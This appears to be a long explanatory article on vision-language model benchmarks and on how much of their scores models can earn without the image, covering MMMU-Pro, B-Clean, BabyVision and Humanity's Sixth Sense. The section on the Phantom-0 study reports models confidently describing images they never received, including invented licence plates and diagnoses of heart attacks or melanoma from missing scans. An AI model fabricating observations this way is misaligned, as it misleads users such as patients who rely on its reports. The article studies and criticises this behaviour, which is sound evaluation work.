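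Shbita, Li and Gentile (2026) argued in *WikiVQABench* that the knowledge such datasets require is often shallow. They had a language model write questions about Wikipedia images using facts from Wikidata, a public database. People then rejected any questions that were wrong or could be answered from the image alone, leaving 344 of 2,369. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70.3%, and the open model InternVL3-78B did best with 75.6%, though with so few questions each score has a margin of error of almost five points. A good score does not necessarily mean that a model interprets images well, because about a fifth of the questions ask for classifications or codes, such as those in a medical index, and the check for outside knowledge did not test whether a model could answer without the image.

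Leading models have since closed most of the gap on the older benchmarks. The table gives scores in percent. The models' developers reported the later scores (Alibaba for Qwen2-VL-72B, Google for PaLM-E and Gemini 3 Pro). The DocVQA row uses that benchmark's main measure, which gives partial credit for answers that differ from the correct one by a few characters.

| Benchmark | Best model in the original paper | People | Later model |
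|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 26.6 | 85.0 | 85.5 (Qwen2-VL-72B, 2024) |
| DocVQA | 66.5 | 98.1 | 96.5 (Qwen2-VL-72B, 2024) |
| ChartQA | 51.8 | – | 88.3 (Qwen2-VL-72B, 2024) |
| CharXiv, reasoning | 47.1 | 80.5 | 81.4 (Gemini 3 Pro, 2025) |
| OK-VQA | 27.8 | – | about 66 (PaLM-E, 2023) |

People scored only 80.5% on CharXiv. Wang and colleagues suspected that marking errors or careless participants had lowered the score, since the questions need no specialist knowledge. A model that matches the human score may therefore still make mistakes that people would not.

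### University exams

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) raised the required knowledge from general to university level. Its roughly 11,500 questions come from college exams, quizzes and textbooks, and cover 30 subjects in six areas: art and design, business, science, health and medicine, humanities and social science, and technology and engineering. The images include diagrams, chemical structures, medical scans, maps and sheet music. In one question, the model must identify which of four named musical intervals is written incorrectly on a staff.

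GPT-4V scored 55.7%. The best open models scored about 34% with the images, and GPT-4 scored about the same with only the text. Either the images helped the open models very little or the models' weaker general knowledge cancelled out the advantage, and the scores can't show which.

*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tried to make the images matter more, in three steps:

1. **Removing questions that text-only models solve.** Four open language models answered each question ten times without the image. A model counted as able to answer a question if it was right more than five times, and the researchers dropped any question that at least three of the four could answer. They then drew 60 of the remaining questions from each of the 30 subjects.
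2. **Widening the options to ten.** Human experts, with help from language models, wrote additional wrong options, and also removed questions that did not really depend on the image. This left 1,730 questions and lowered the chance level from 25% to 10%.
3. **Placing the question inside the image.** In a second version of the test, the model gets no text, only a screenshot or photograph that shows the question, the options and the picture together. People often give a model a problem in this form.

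The first step removes only questions whose answers four language models from 2024 could guess, so a stronger language model may be able to answer some of the rest.

Increasing the number of answer options from four to ten lowered GPT-4o's score from 64.7% to 54.0%. Much of the drop came from fewer correct answers by chance. If GPT-4o could answer some questions and chose at random on the rest, a score of 64.7% with four options means it could answer about 53%. With ten options, it would then have scored about 58%. The remaining drop of nearly four points probably occurred because the new wrong options were more plausible.

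Placing the question inside the image lowered GPT-4o's score further, to 49.7%. LLaVA-OneVision-72B, a large open model, fell from 38.0% to 24.0%. Both versions use the same questions and require the same knowledge, so the drop must come from how well the models process the image, including the text in it.

Scores have risen quickly since. OpenAI reported 84.2% for GPT-5 on MMMU in August 2025, close to the 88.6% scored by the strongest group of human experts. On MMMU-Pro, Google reported in February 2026 that its Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.5%, the older Gemini 3 Pro 81.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 79.5%. The test has only 1,730 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about two points, too large to rank the three models. DatologyAI's check of the labels also suggests that some reference answers are wrong, in which case a model that answered every question correctly would score below 100%.

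By early 2026, MMMU-Pro was close to saturation among the leading models, although it still separated them from weaker ones. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj give Gemini 3 Pro as an example of how fast models now saturate reasoning benchmarks. They also point out that many questions in such tests come from exams, textbooks and widely available web pages, which makes contamination likely and hard to rule out.

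### One score for two abilities

To answer the music question in MMMU, a model has to read the notes correctly and know how each interval is built. A newer model that gets it right may have become better at locating notes on a staff, or it may have learned more music theory. Similarly, the WikiVQABench question "What taxonomic group does the spider in the image belong to?" requires both recognising the spider and knowing how biologists classify it, so a newer model's success could come from an improvement in either.

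The same rise in a benchmark score can come from better image reading or better knowledge. Suppose a model reads the image correctly on 70% of questions and has the necessary knowledge on 70%, independently of each other, and answers correctly only when both conditions hold. It scores 49%. If either rate rises to 90% while the other stays at 70%, it scores 63%.

There is a good case for testing reading and recognition together, since people who use these systems need both. A blind person who photographs a can of soup wants to know what is in it, whether the system reads the label or recognises the brand. Mathew and colleagues make a related argument about documents. Researchers had long treated recognising characters, extracting tables and finding form fields as separate tasks, but a system that combined them would not necessarily understand a whole page. Testing the complete task comes closer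 to measuring what users want.

A score that mixes visual ability with knowledge can't show that models have become better at seeing, which matters when people use it to predict performance elsewhere. A model that has learned more medicine without seeing any better will do better on exam questions about scans, but it may misread a pressure gauge as often as before.

### Holding one ability fixed

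Researchers can separate what a model sees from what it knows by changing one and keeping the other the same. In an early example from the ChartQA paper, one model extracted a table of numbers from the chart and then answered from the table and the image. It scored 45.52% with its own table and 61.84% with the correct one, so errors in reading the chart lowered its score by about 16 points. Most of the remaining errors must have come from later steps, such as arithmetic with several operations, which the model could not do.

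Marino and colleagues tested how much better image features help on OK-VQA by giving the same VQA model features from three networks of increasing size. The model scored 23.64% with the smallest network and 26.41% with the largest, while a question-only model scored 14.93%. The image mattered, but better features helped only a little, so they concluded that the difficulty lay mainly in finding and using the right knowledge.

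CharXiv tests chart reading and reasoning with separate questions. Its descriptive questions only ask what is on the chart, so they measure how well a model reads it. Two open models, DeepSeek VL and MoAI, scored almost the same on the reasoning questions, at 17.10% and 17.50%, but DeepSeek VL answered 45.80% of the descriptive questions correctly and MoAI 28.70%. The reasoning scores alone would not show this large difference in chart reading. Every model that did well on the reasoning questions also did well on the descriptive ones.

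Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct comparison in *Vision-DeepResearch Benchmark*, using five benchmarks with questions that need outside knowledge. In some runs, a caption written by a large vision-language model replaced the image. In others, the model could search the web with text. The table gives the scores of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in percent.

| What the model had | SimpleVQA | LiveVQA | FVQA | BrowseComp-VL | MMSearch |
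|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 69.7 | 60.3 | 60.7 | 43.1 | 39.8 |
| Caption instead of image | 54.0 | 46.3 | 37.3 | 38.1 | 28.1 |
| Image and text search | 67.3 | 72.7 | 69.3 | 49.9 | 57.3 |
| Caption and text search | 54.7 | 56.0 | 43.0 | 43.9 | 33.3 |

With the caption instead of the image, Gemini kept between 61% and 88% of its score. For most of the questions it could answer, one general description written without knowledge of the question was enough. Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that models can often bypass the visual evidence, which goes a little too far because another model had looked at the image to write the caption. If the caption names the building in the photograph, that model has already done the difficult visual work.

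Text search raised Gemini's score by 7 to 18 points on four of the five benchmarks, with the same model and images. If those gains had appeared between two versions of a model, a reader might easily have mistaken them for better vision. Tongyi-DeepResearch, a model that takes only text, was given captions and text search. It scored slightly higher than Gemini did with the images alone on LiveVQA and BrowseComp-VL, and five points higher on MMSearch.

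Zeng and colleagues then built VDR-Bench, a benchmark meant to make the image necessary. Annotators cropped an object, such as a logo, out of a crowded photograph and identified it with an image search. A program then linked the object to related facts to produce questions, such as where the company behind the logo has its headquarters. People removed questions that a model could answer from the text or general knowledge.

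Gemini scored 8.2% on VDR-Bench with the image and 4.6% with a caption, so the questions are harder to answer from a description. Each question requires recognising an object and then following a chain of facts, so a low score alone does not show which step failed. To help distinguish these failures, Zeng and colleagues separately score whether a system's searches found the right object and whether its final answer was correct.

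## Testing current models with the image removed

A caption still gives a model much of the image's content. Giving the model only the question is a stricter test, which Agrawal and colleagues ran in 2015. Their model learned its language priors from the benchmark's own training questions, while current models learn theirs mostly from the web. A benchmark's question-only score can therefore rise as language models improve, even if its questions stay the same.

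### Three kinds of question that don't need the image

*Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, the DatologyAI study of 33 datasets, describes three kinds of question that models can answer without the image. Some need only world knowledge. The answer to "How many stages are in the development of a mosquito?", from the science-diagram test AI2D, is 4 whatever the diagram looks like. Others depend on a visual stereotype, such as "What color is the toilet?" from VQA v2, where "white" is usually right. The rest are arithmetic or logic problems. One from MathVision, a set of competition problems, asks how many times the digit 2 is used in writing the numbers from 1 to 30.

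A benchmark builder can make a stereotype question useful by choosing an image that breaks the stereotype, such as a photograph of a blue toilet. The other two kinds need rewriting because their answers are the same for every image. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) gives the example of "What is the capital of Nebraska?", which becomes a visual question if it asks instead for the capital of the area highlighted on a map.

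The MMStar benchmark was an early attempt to filter out questions that models can answer without the image. To build it, researchers first gave more than 20 language models only the text of six popular benchmarks. Google's Gemini Pro scored 42.9% on MMMU, a university-level test where random choice scores 22.1%. In ScienceQA, a school science test, 57.2% of the questions were answered correctly by at least six of eight strong language models, as were 46.2% of those in AI2D.

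These scores depended heavily on the prompt. Qwen1.5-72B scored 21.4% on MMMU, no better than chance, but 42.4% after the researchers put two worked examples in the prompt, which reduced refusals and badly formatted answers. A low question-only score may therefore reflect only a poor prompt.

The paper's evidence of contamination also depends on the prompt. Sphinx-X-MoE, a vision-language model, scored 43.6% on MMMU without images and 44.8% with them, while the language model it was built on scored 25.7%. The researchers suspected that test items had leaked into the additional training on images and text. But the language model scored 35.1% when given two worked examples, which cuts the gap from 17.9 points to 8.5. Yi-VL-34B led its language model by 15 points on ScienceQA, and worked examples cut that lead to 0.7. Much of the apparent leakage was probably practice at answering in the right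 format.

MMStar consists of 1,500 questions chosen by hand from those that at most two of eight language models could answer. The best model, a version of GPT-4V, scored 57.1%. The filter used language models from early 2024, so newer ones may be able to guess some of the remaining answers without the image.

### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

Asadi and colleagues at Stanford tested how models answer questions about an image that was not provided. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions such as "What is the license plate number shown?" They used GPT-5 to judge the answers and counted a *mirage* whenever a model described the missing image without expressing doubt or mentioning that it was missing. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all did this more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate, BYR 3342. Asked to identify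 the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle.

Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in benchmark prompts, raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them. This behaviour could do harm outside a benchmark, for example if a patient's photograph fails to upload. Gemini 3 Pro was asked 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image. It reported diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, much more often than normal results. The prompt falsely stated that an image was attached, as software might after a failed upload.

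Models seem better at recognising that evidence is missing than at declining to answer because of it. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) asked models questions about ordinary photographs that did not contain the answer. Eight open models declined to answer 11.4% of these questions, and three commercial models declined 16.3%. When the prompt asked whether the question was answerable, the open models recognised 78.0% of the unanswerable questions and the commercial models 94.9%. But the commercial models then also wrongly rejected almost a third of the answerable questions. He and Chen suggest that training mostly rewards models for giving an answer, which would also explain why a model answers a question about an image it never received.

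### How much of the score is left

Asadi and colleagues then ran GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models of late 2025, on six benchmarks with and without the images. Two of the benchmarks use video and three are medical or biological. For each model and benchmark they calculated a *mirage score*:

mirage score = accuracy without the image / accuracy with the image

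On average, the models kept 70–80% of their scores when the images were removed. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks near the top.

The mirage score does not correct for lucky guesses. VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, consists of 430 yes/no questions. A model that scored 70% on it with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of about 71%. Asadi and colleagues suggest that medical questions are easier to guess because medicine depends so much on statistics, but the yes/no format may be part of the reason.

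MMMU-Pro, the harder version of MMMU, shows how much the correction matters. GPT-5.1 answered 829 of its 1,730 questions without the images, or 47.9%, and scored 76.0% with them, so it kept 63% of its score. The correction for guessing used earlier for GPT-4o, written for *N* options, is

share it can answer = (score − 1/*N*) / (1 − 1/*N*)

With four answer options, GPT-5.1 answered 30.6% of the questions correctly without the images and 68.0% with them, so it kept about 45% of its score, not 63%.

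This calculation depends on the number of options, which is uncertain. Asadi and colleagues describe MMMU-Pro as a four-option test, but the usual version of *MMMU-Pro* has ten. A four-option version exists and is the default in the EvalScope testing toolkit, according to its *mmmu pro* documentation. The scores with images may come from elsewhere, since those in the Stanford paper match Google DeepMind's listed figures to the decimal: 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, 68.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 76.0% for GPT-5.1. If the scores with images came from a ten-option test and the scores without them from a four-option one, the mirage score compares two different tests.

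| Options without the image | Options with the image | Share of its score that GPT-5.1 kept, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 45% |
| 10 | 10 | 57% |
| 4 | 10 | 42% |

On any of these assumptions, GPT-5.1 could answer a large share of MMMU-Pro from the text alone. That is a serious weakness in a benchmark whose builders had already removed the questions that four language models could answer.

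### A text model that topped a chest X-ray test

Asadi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data probably did not include the questions. On a held-out test set, the model beat all the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

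The question-only model of 2015 also beat people, but those people had not seen the images, whereas the radiologists had the X-rays. A score on ReXVQA is poor evidence of skill at reading X-rays, since a program can get the top score from patterns in the text. But the result shows little about how the leading models got their scores, because they did not have the same training on ReXVQA's questions.

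### Telling the model that the image is missing

Researchers often find guessable questions by telling a model that there is no image and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with sending the question as if an image were attached. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried when it was told that the image was missing. On MMMU-Pro, its score was lower in 23 of the 30 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

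Asadi and colleagues conclude that the model works in two ways. When told that the image is missing, it reasons cautiously from the question. Otherwise it behaves as if it had the image, and uses patterns in the benchmark that people can't easily find. They say this account is an inference that needs testing. Another possible explanation is that a model commits to an answer more readily when it expects an image, as the language models in the MMStar study did after two worked examples. Whatever the cause, a filter that asks models to guess will miss some questions that models can answer without the image.

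Without the images, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on two benchmarks when the prompt named the benchmark than when it did not. The researchers suggest that the model had learned the patterns of these datasets from public copies, including leaked test items.

### Removing the questions that models can guess

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method that cleans a benchmark for a particular group of models. Each model answers every question without the image. The researchers then remove every question that at least one model got right and compare the models on the rest, with the images included. An optional further step, which they did not use here, is to train a text-only model on the removed questions and discard any remaining questions it can answer.

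The paper applies B-Clean to three models and three benchmarks. MedXpertQA-MM has medical questions and MicroVQA has questions about microscope images, both with five answer options. The table gives accuracy in percent. The first column of scores is calculated from the paper's counts of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Model | No image, all questions | Image, all questions | Image, remaining questions |
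|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (428 of 1,730 remain) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 67.1 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 68.2 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (514 of 2,000 remain) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 41.1 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 39.1 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 52.3 |
| MicroVQA (240 of 1,042 remain) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 22.1 |
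| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 23.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score with images on all three benchmarks and the lowest without them, so its lead did not come from better guessing. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and 36.7 points higher with them. This conflicts with the paper's statement that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. The two experiments may have used different prompts.

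If three models guessed at random, B-Clean would remove 58% of a four-option benchmark, by the formula given earlier. It would remove 49% with five options and 27% with ten. B-Clean removed 74–77%. The models tended to get the same questions right, as one would expect if some questions are easier to guess. If their successes on MMMU-Pro had been unrelated, B-Clean would have removed about 85% of it instead of 75%. But B-Clean removes more questions by luck with each added model, and with ten random guessers it would remove 94% of a four-option test.

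The remaining questions are also an unfair sample. Suppose a model leans towards the same answer with or without the image. B-Clean removes the question if that answer is correct and keeps it if the answer is wrong. The cleaned benchmark therefore collects questions on which the models' priors are wrong, and a model that combines its priors with the image will score lower on it than on typical questions. This could partly explain the MicroVQA results, which are close to the 20% expected from random guessing. The models may also be poor at interpreting microscope images, and these figures aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

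Asadi and colleagues stress that the order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks. Both times, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places. On the cleaned versions, the two models' scores differ by about five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, too few to establish which is better.

The researchers caution that B-Clean scores are relative and apply only to the models used in the cleaning. They add that the method may leave in some questions that a model could guess, and that a high removal rate doesn't prove a benchmark is bad, since leaks and lucky patterns also contribute.

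### Counting correct guesses over 27 models

DatologyAI gave its 27 small open models only the text of the 33 datasets and removed the questions they could answer. The general category had 220,413 questions, 97% from VQA v2 and the rest from MMBench and MMMU-Pro, and 72% of them were removed. The company says that over 70% of VQA v2 can be answered from language priors alone.

The figure is so high because, for VQA v2 and most other datasets with free-form answers, one correct answer from any of the 27 models was enough to remove a question. No single model could have answered 72% of VQA v2's questions, because the paired photographs limit even a perfect guesser to about 60%, by the estimate given earlier. If one model answers "white" for a toilet and another answers "blue", the filter removes the question for both the white toilet and the blue one. It also removes any yes/no question on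 which two models disagree, whatever the image shows.

The same effect appears in chart questions. DatologyAI describes them as almost impossible to answer without the image, so it set the threshold at one model, but the filter still removed 48% of them. With 27 attempts, some model often guesses a plausible number or label.

For multiple-choice questions, the company raised the threshold to allow for lucky guesses. It set the threshold at six models for four-option questions, because about a quarter of 27 random guessers would be right on average. But if all 27 models guessed independently and at random, more than six would be right on 53% of the questions, and the filter would remove those questions even if nothing was wrong with them.

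The drop in an average model's score is more informative than these counts. Removing the image lowered accuracy by 60.2 points on counting questions and 42.3 points on questions about where an object is, but by only 13.0 points on maths and logic. Accuracy on spatial reasoning also fell by only 14.9 points, which DatologyAI attributes to language priors. A simpler explanation is that these scores had little room to fall, since most of the models scored below 20% on the original spatial questions with the images.

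### Averaging over several models

*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) used a method that is less sensitive to luck. It collected 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks and gave only the text to five models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model answered every question eight times. The average accuracy without images was 66.7% on AI2D and 51.2% on MMMU. In 2024, Gemini Pro, the best text-only model on MMMU in the MMStar study, scored about eight points lower on both benchmarks. The two studies used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that fixed questions become easier to guess as language models improve.

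Yuan and colleagues removed a question if the 40 answers averaged more than 50% correct, or 80% for yes/no questions. This removed 40.7% of the questions. Random guessing on a four-option question would average 25%, give or take about 7 points, so it would almost never reach 50%. The filter can still keep a question that one model can answer without the image. If one of the five models always answers correctly and the other four guess at random, the average is 40% and the question stays.

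They then also removed faulty questions and those that nearly all models could answer with the image, leaving 7,262. Over the whole process, MMMU lost 84% of its questions, while ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles, lost 4%. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, though removing easy questions must account for part of that.

The ranking of the models barely changed. Its correlation with the original ranking was 0.98, where 1 means identical, and the top three stayed in place. Guessable questions therefore seem to distort scores much more than rankings. However, DatologyAI points out that even a random selection of questions preserves the ranking when the models differ greatly in ability, as these did. Models with similar scores did move, with GPT-5 falling from fifth to eighth and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 18th to 22nd.

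### Questions with almost no text to guess from

A benchmark can also be designed from the start to be hard to answer without the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* uses 540 images from 21 public datasets. For each image, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions. Three were based on the original question or on smaller questions about the image, and the fourth was based on the image alone. Since all the versions use the same images, any difference in scores between them must come from the questions.

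Six small open models scored 1–9% without the images. Qwen3.5-9B, the best of them, scored 69.3% on the original questions with the images and 8.7% without them. On the questions written from the image alone, it scored 42.0% with the images and 3.9% without them. Larger commercial models scored 27–36% on those questions with the images, but the researchers could not afford to test these models without them.

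The low scores on the original questions are surprising, because some of these questions come from AI2D and other datasets that MMGist found easy to guess. The format is a likely reason, since the models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from options. The largest of the six models also has only 11 billion parameters, so stronger models might be able to guess the answers. Human reviewers corrected 42.8% of the reference answers for the questions written from the image alone.

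### What a no-image score can establish

A high question-only score is good evidence that a benchmark is weak, since a system can earn those points without the image. A low score is weaker evidence that a benchmark is sound, because the same model can score much higher with a better prompt, and training on similar questions raised a three-billion-parameter model's score above that of radiologists.

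A model's scores with and without images don't show how often it uses the images when it has them. A model that uses the image for every question and one that uses it only when its priors don't suggest an answer could both score 76% with images and 48% without. On the cleaned version of MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% with images on questions it had got wrong without them. This is well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which is evidence that it does use images.

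Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images, but some readers drew broader conclusions from their study. In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, Gary Marcus took it as support for the view that many jobs requiring visual understanding are probably safe until someone develops entirely new techniques. The study tested models on benchmarks with the images removed, which is weak evidence about how well they would do those jobs with images.

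Asadi and colleagues recommend reporting the difference between scores with and without the image. This is better than the score with the image alone, but it penalises models that know more. Suppose two models can each work out the answer from the image for 60% of the questions. One can also answer 20% of all questions from the text and the other 50%, independently of whether they can use the image. They score 68% and 80% with the images, so the differences are 48 and 30 points, although the two models use images equally well. Dividing the difference by the share of questions the model missed without the image corrects for this:

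(score with image − score without image) / (1 − score without image)

This gives 60% for both models. It assumes that the image never turns a right answer into a wrong one, which may not hold for real models.

Comparing individual answers with and without the image doesn't settle the matter either. *Mirage Probes* (2026) labels an answer as mirage-like if it closely resembles the one the model gives without the image, but notes that this is only an indirect sign, because nobody can tell from an answer alone whether it came from the image. Changing the image is more direct, as in the tests that replaced an object in the photograph. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trains models to decline questions when the image is blank or wrong. Most of the remaining failures involved wrong images that were hard to tell from the right ones.

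## Visual tasks that people find easy

Some benchmarks use questions that almost anyone can answer by looking, without special knowledge. A model can't make up for misreading the image by knowing more chemistry, as it can on an exam-style test such as MMMU-Pro. People score close to 100%, so the gap between people and models also seems easy to interpret.

### BLINK, BlindTest and ZeroBench

BLINK, from 2024, turns 14 standard computer-vision tasks into 3,807 multiple-choice questions. One type marks two points on a photograph and asks which is closer to the camera. People scored 95.7%, while GPT-4V, the best model at the time, scored 51.3%. Random guessing would have scored 38%, because many of the questions have only two options. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites the BLINK results as early evidence of the gap between people and models.

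BlindTest, from the 2024 paper *Vision language models are blind*, uses simple shapes drawn by a program. A model has to determine whether two circles overlap, how often two lines cross or which letter of a word is circled. The paper assumes that people would answer every question correctly. Four leading models averaged less than 60%, but the title overstates their failure, since the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got about three quarters of the questions right.

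ZeroBench, from 2025, only partly belongs in this group because many of its 100 handmade visual puzzles take a person several careful steps. It also includes 334 easier sub-questions. Its builders wanted a test that no current model could pass, so they dropped candidate questions that strong models could answer. All 20 models they tested scored 0% on the main questions. The test has lasted well, and Yuan and colleagues removed very few of its questions when they built MMGist in 2026.

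### BabyVision

BabyVision, released in January 2026, goes back to tasks that are easy for people. Chen and colleagues took its 22 task types from textbooks for children under 12 and from standard tests of visual development. They chose about 100 example pictures and collected about 4,000 similar ones from the web, then discarded those that contained a lot of text or required cultural knowledge. Annotators wrote a question, an answer and a worked solution for each suitable picture, and two experts had to agree on the answer. This left 388 questions, about two thirds of which are not multiple choice.

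Sixteen adults with university degrees answered the whole test and scored 94.1%. The table gives scores in percent for some of the task types.

| Task | People | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 | 14.2 |
| Following tangled lines | 100 | 83.3 | 55.6 | 0 |
| Mazes | 95.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 | 8.3 |
| Counting stacked blocks, some hidden | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 | 9.1 |
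| Finding two identical figures | 80.0 | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| Choosing the view from another side | 93.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 19.8 |
| Completing a logical pattern | 100 | 67.9 | 67.9 | 19.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 were 1.5 points apart on MMMU-Pro but are 15 points apart here. The scores for single tasks are based on few questions (about nine for the tangled lines, judging by the increments in the scores), so small differences between them mean little.

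Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each group. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 points, or four questions, below the six-year-olds. Because the gap is only four questions and all the children came from one school, the comparison is suggestive at best. It doesn't justify giving Gemini a mental age, for the same reasons that applied to the "4.74 year old" model of 2015.

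In one question, three winding lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro described the route of each line in words, went wrong where the lines cross, and swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core. Chen and colleagues think the general problem is that a model turns a curve into a verbal description that loses its exact shape, while a person follows the curve directly.

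If that is right, a model that could draw its answer might do better. Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of the questions for image generators, which had to mark the solution on the picture. The best one, Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3% right, and none of the three generators solved a single maze. The researchers warn against comparing these scores with the others, since both the models and the grading differ. The result neither supports nor refutes their explanation.

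### Humanity's Sixth Sense

BabyVision's questions are about what a picture shows, while those in Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS) are about what a picture or video implies. The data company Scale AI and the AI company Elorian released HSS in October 2026. A person can usually tell whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why someone has stopped running for a bus. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) sorts such inferences into four areas: what happened before or will happen next, how things fit together in space, what people intend, and which pattern or rule a scene follows.

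Three rules decide which questions are allowed:

- **No pure perception.** If an enlarged detail of the picture would make the answer obvious, the question tests eyesight and is excluded.
- **No expertise.** Any attentive adult must be able to answer without calculation, academic knowledge or professional training.
- **No disagreement.** Independent reviewers must agree unanimously on the answer.

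Annotators wrote 3,466 questions. Three rounds of review cut these to 1,164, then 559, then 522, or 15.1% of the original. Reviewers removed most of the rejected questions in the first round, usually because the answer was already visible or the question was subjective. The final set has 288 images and 234 video clips totaling 17.6 hours.

The first rule is hard to apply, and some of the published questions seem to break it. One is whether two actors in white costumes are touching any of the other performers. Another is whether the chains between a team of horses and a plough are carrying its weight, and the reference answer is yes, because the chains are straight and taut. A sharp enlargement would seem to answer both questions.

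Models answer in their own words. Each question has a rubric of one or more criteria, 723 in total across the questions, and an answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion in its rubric. The judge, Claude Opus 5, gets the question, the reference answer and the rubric, but not the picture. In one video, a woman takes work from other workers, inspects it and hands it back. A model that called her an inspector but didn't mention that she hands the work back met half of the rubric and got no credit. Only the 28.5% of questions with more than one criterion allow such partial matches. Judges from OpenAI and Google ranked the five models they regraded in the same order, although OpenAI's judge was about two points stricter.

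The table gives results in percent for people, the four best of the 25 models in the paper, and the best model without the pictures and videos.

| Who answers | All | Images | Videos | Questions about people's intentions and roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1 | 94.1 | 91.9 | 89.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6 | 55.6 | 51.1 | 46.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.6 | 45.5 | 47.9 | 36.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6 | 51.3 | 36.5 | 34.8 |
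| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6 | 47.2 | 34.8 | 40.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no image or video | 6.6 | 2.4 | 11.7 | 4.8 |

By late October, Scale Labs, which runs the public ranking, listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 55.4%. Its lead over GPT-6 Astra was 1.8 points, less than the margin of error of about four points on each score.

The human score of 93.1% comes from twenty annotators. They said they were unsure about 63 of the 522 questions, but they still got 85.7% of those right. The score is high partly because unanimous review had already removed the questions on which people disagreed.

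Part of the gap on videos may arise because most models receive only still frames, sampled at two per second up to a maximum of 500. A 28-minute clip is therefore reduced to one frame every 3.4 seconds. GPT-6 Astra scored 33.8% with ten frames per video and 51.7% with up to 500. But the gap on still images is almost as wide, so missing frames can't be the main cause.

GPT-6 Astra's 6.6% without images may understate its true question-only score. Guo and colleagues say that they held everything else fixed, but the instructions for this run told the model not to guess and to admit when it lacked information. Such a prompt lowered GPT-5.1's scores in tests by Asadi and colleagues. GPT-6 Astra's true score is probably still low, because the questions are about particular scenes. Without the media, the model got only four questions right on all three attempts and 67 right at least once. Many of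 these questions have two possible answers, such as whether a rower passed in front of a boat or behind it.

### What the models got wrong

Guo and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 assign a cause to 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models. In 53% of cases the model had misread something visible, such as which way a person was facing, how large an object was or who was who. In 41% it had missed or misread something the scene only implied, such as an earlier event or a motive. Only 5% were errors of reasoning from facts the model had right. Misreading something visible accounted for 66% of the errors on still images, while 57% of the errors on videos concerned things that were only implied.

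Most errors on the benchmark were classed as perception errors, even though it excludes questions that test only perception. This can happen because judging whether a car fits a gap, for example, requires estimating both sizes, and a model can get the sizes wrong before it reasons about them. But the percentages are one model's judgments, based only on the question, the reference answer and the wrong answer. Without the picture, it could not check whether the model being tested had missed a detail or had noticed it and drawn the wrong conclusion.

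The models also tend to fail in the same way. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents six questions that GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all got wrong on all three attempts, with the same wrong answer each time. One shows a shelf of law journals and asks whether two more volumes would fit. All three models answered no, but there is room in the gaps between the books. In another, a striped flag is flying towards the camera, and the models answered that the wind was blowing from right to left. Elorian evidently picked these six because every model failed them, so they are not typical of a test on which the best model gets more than half right, but they show that some of the errors are stable. Four of the six questions have only two plausible answers, so random guessing would have done better.

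### Tools and longer reasoning

People often look twice, so Guo and colleagues gave four models the same chance. They ran the models on 388 of the questions inside Claude Code and Codex, which let a model write and run code to enlarge parts of a picture or pull extra frames from a video.

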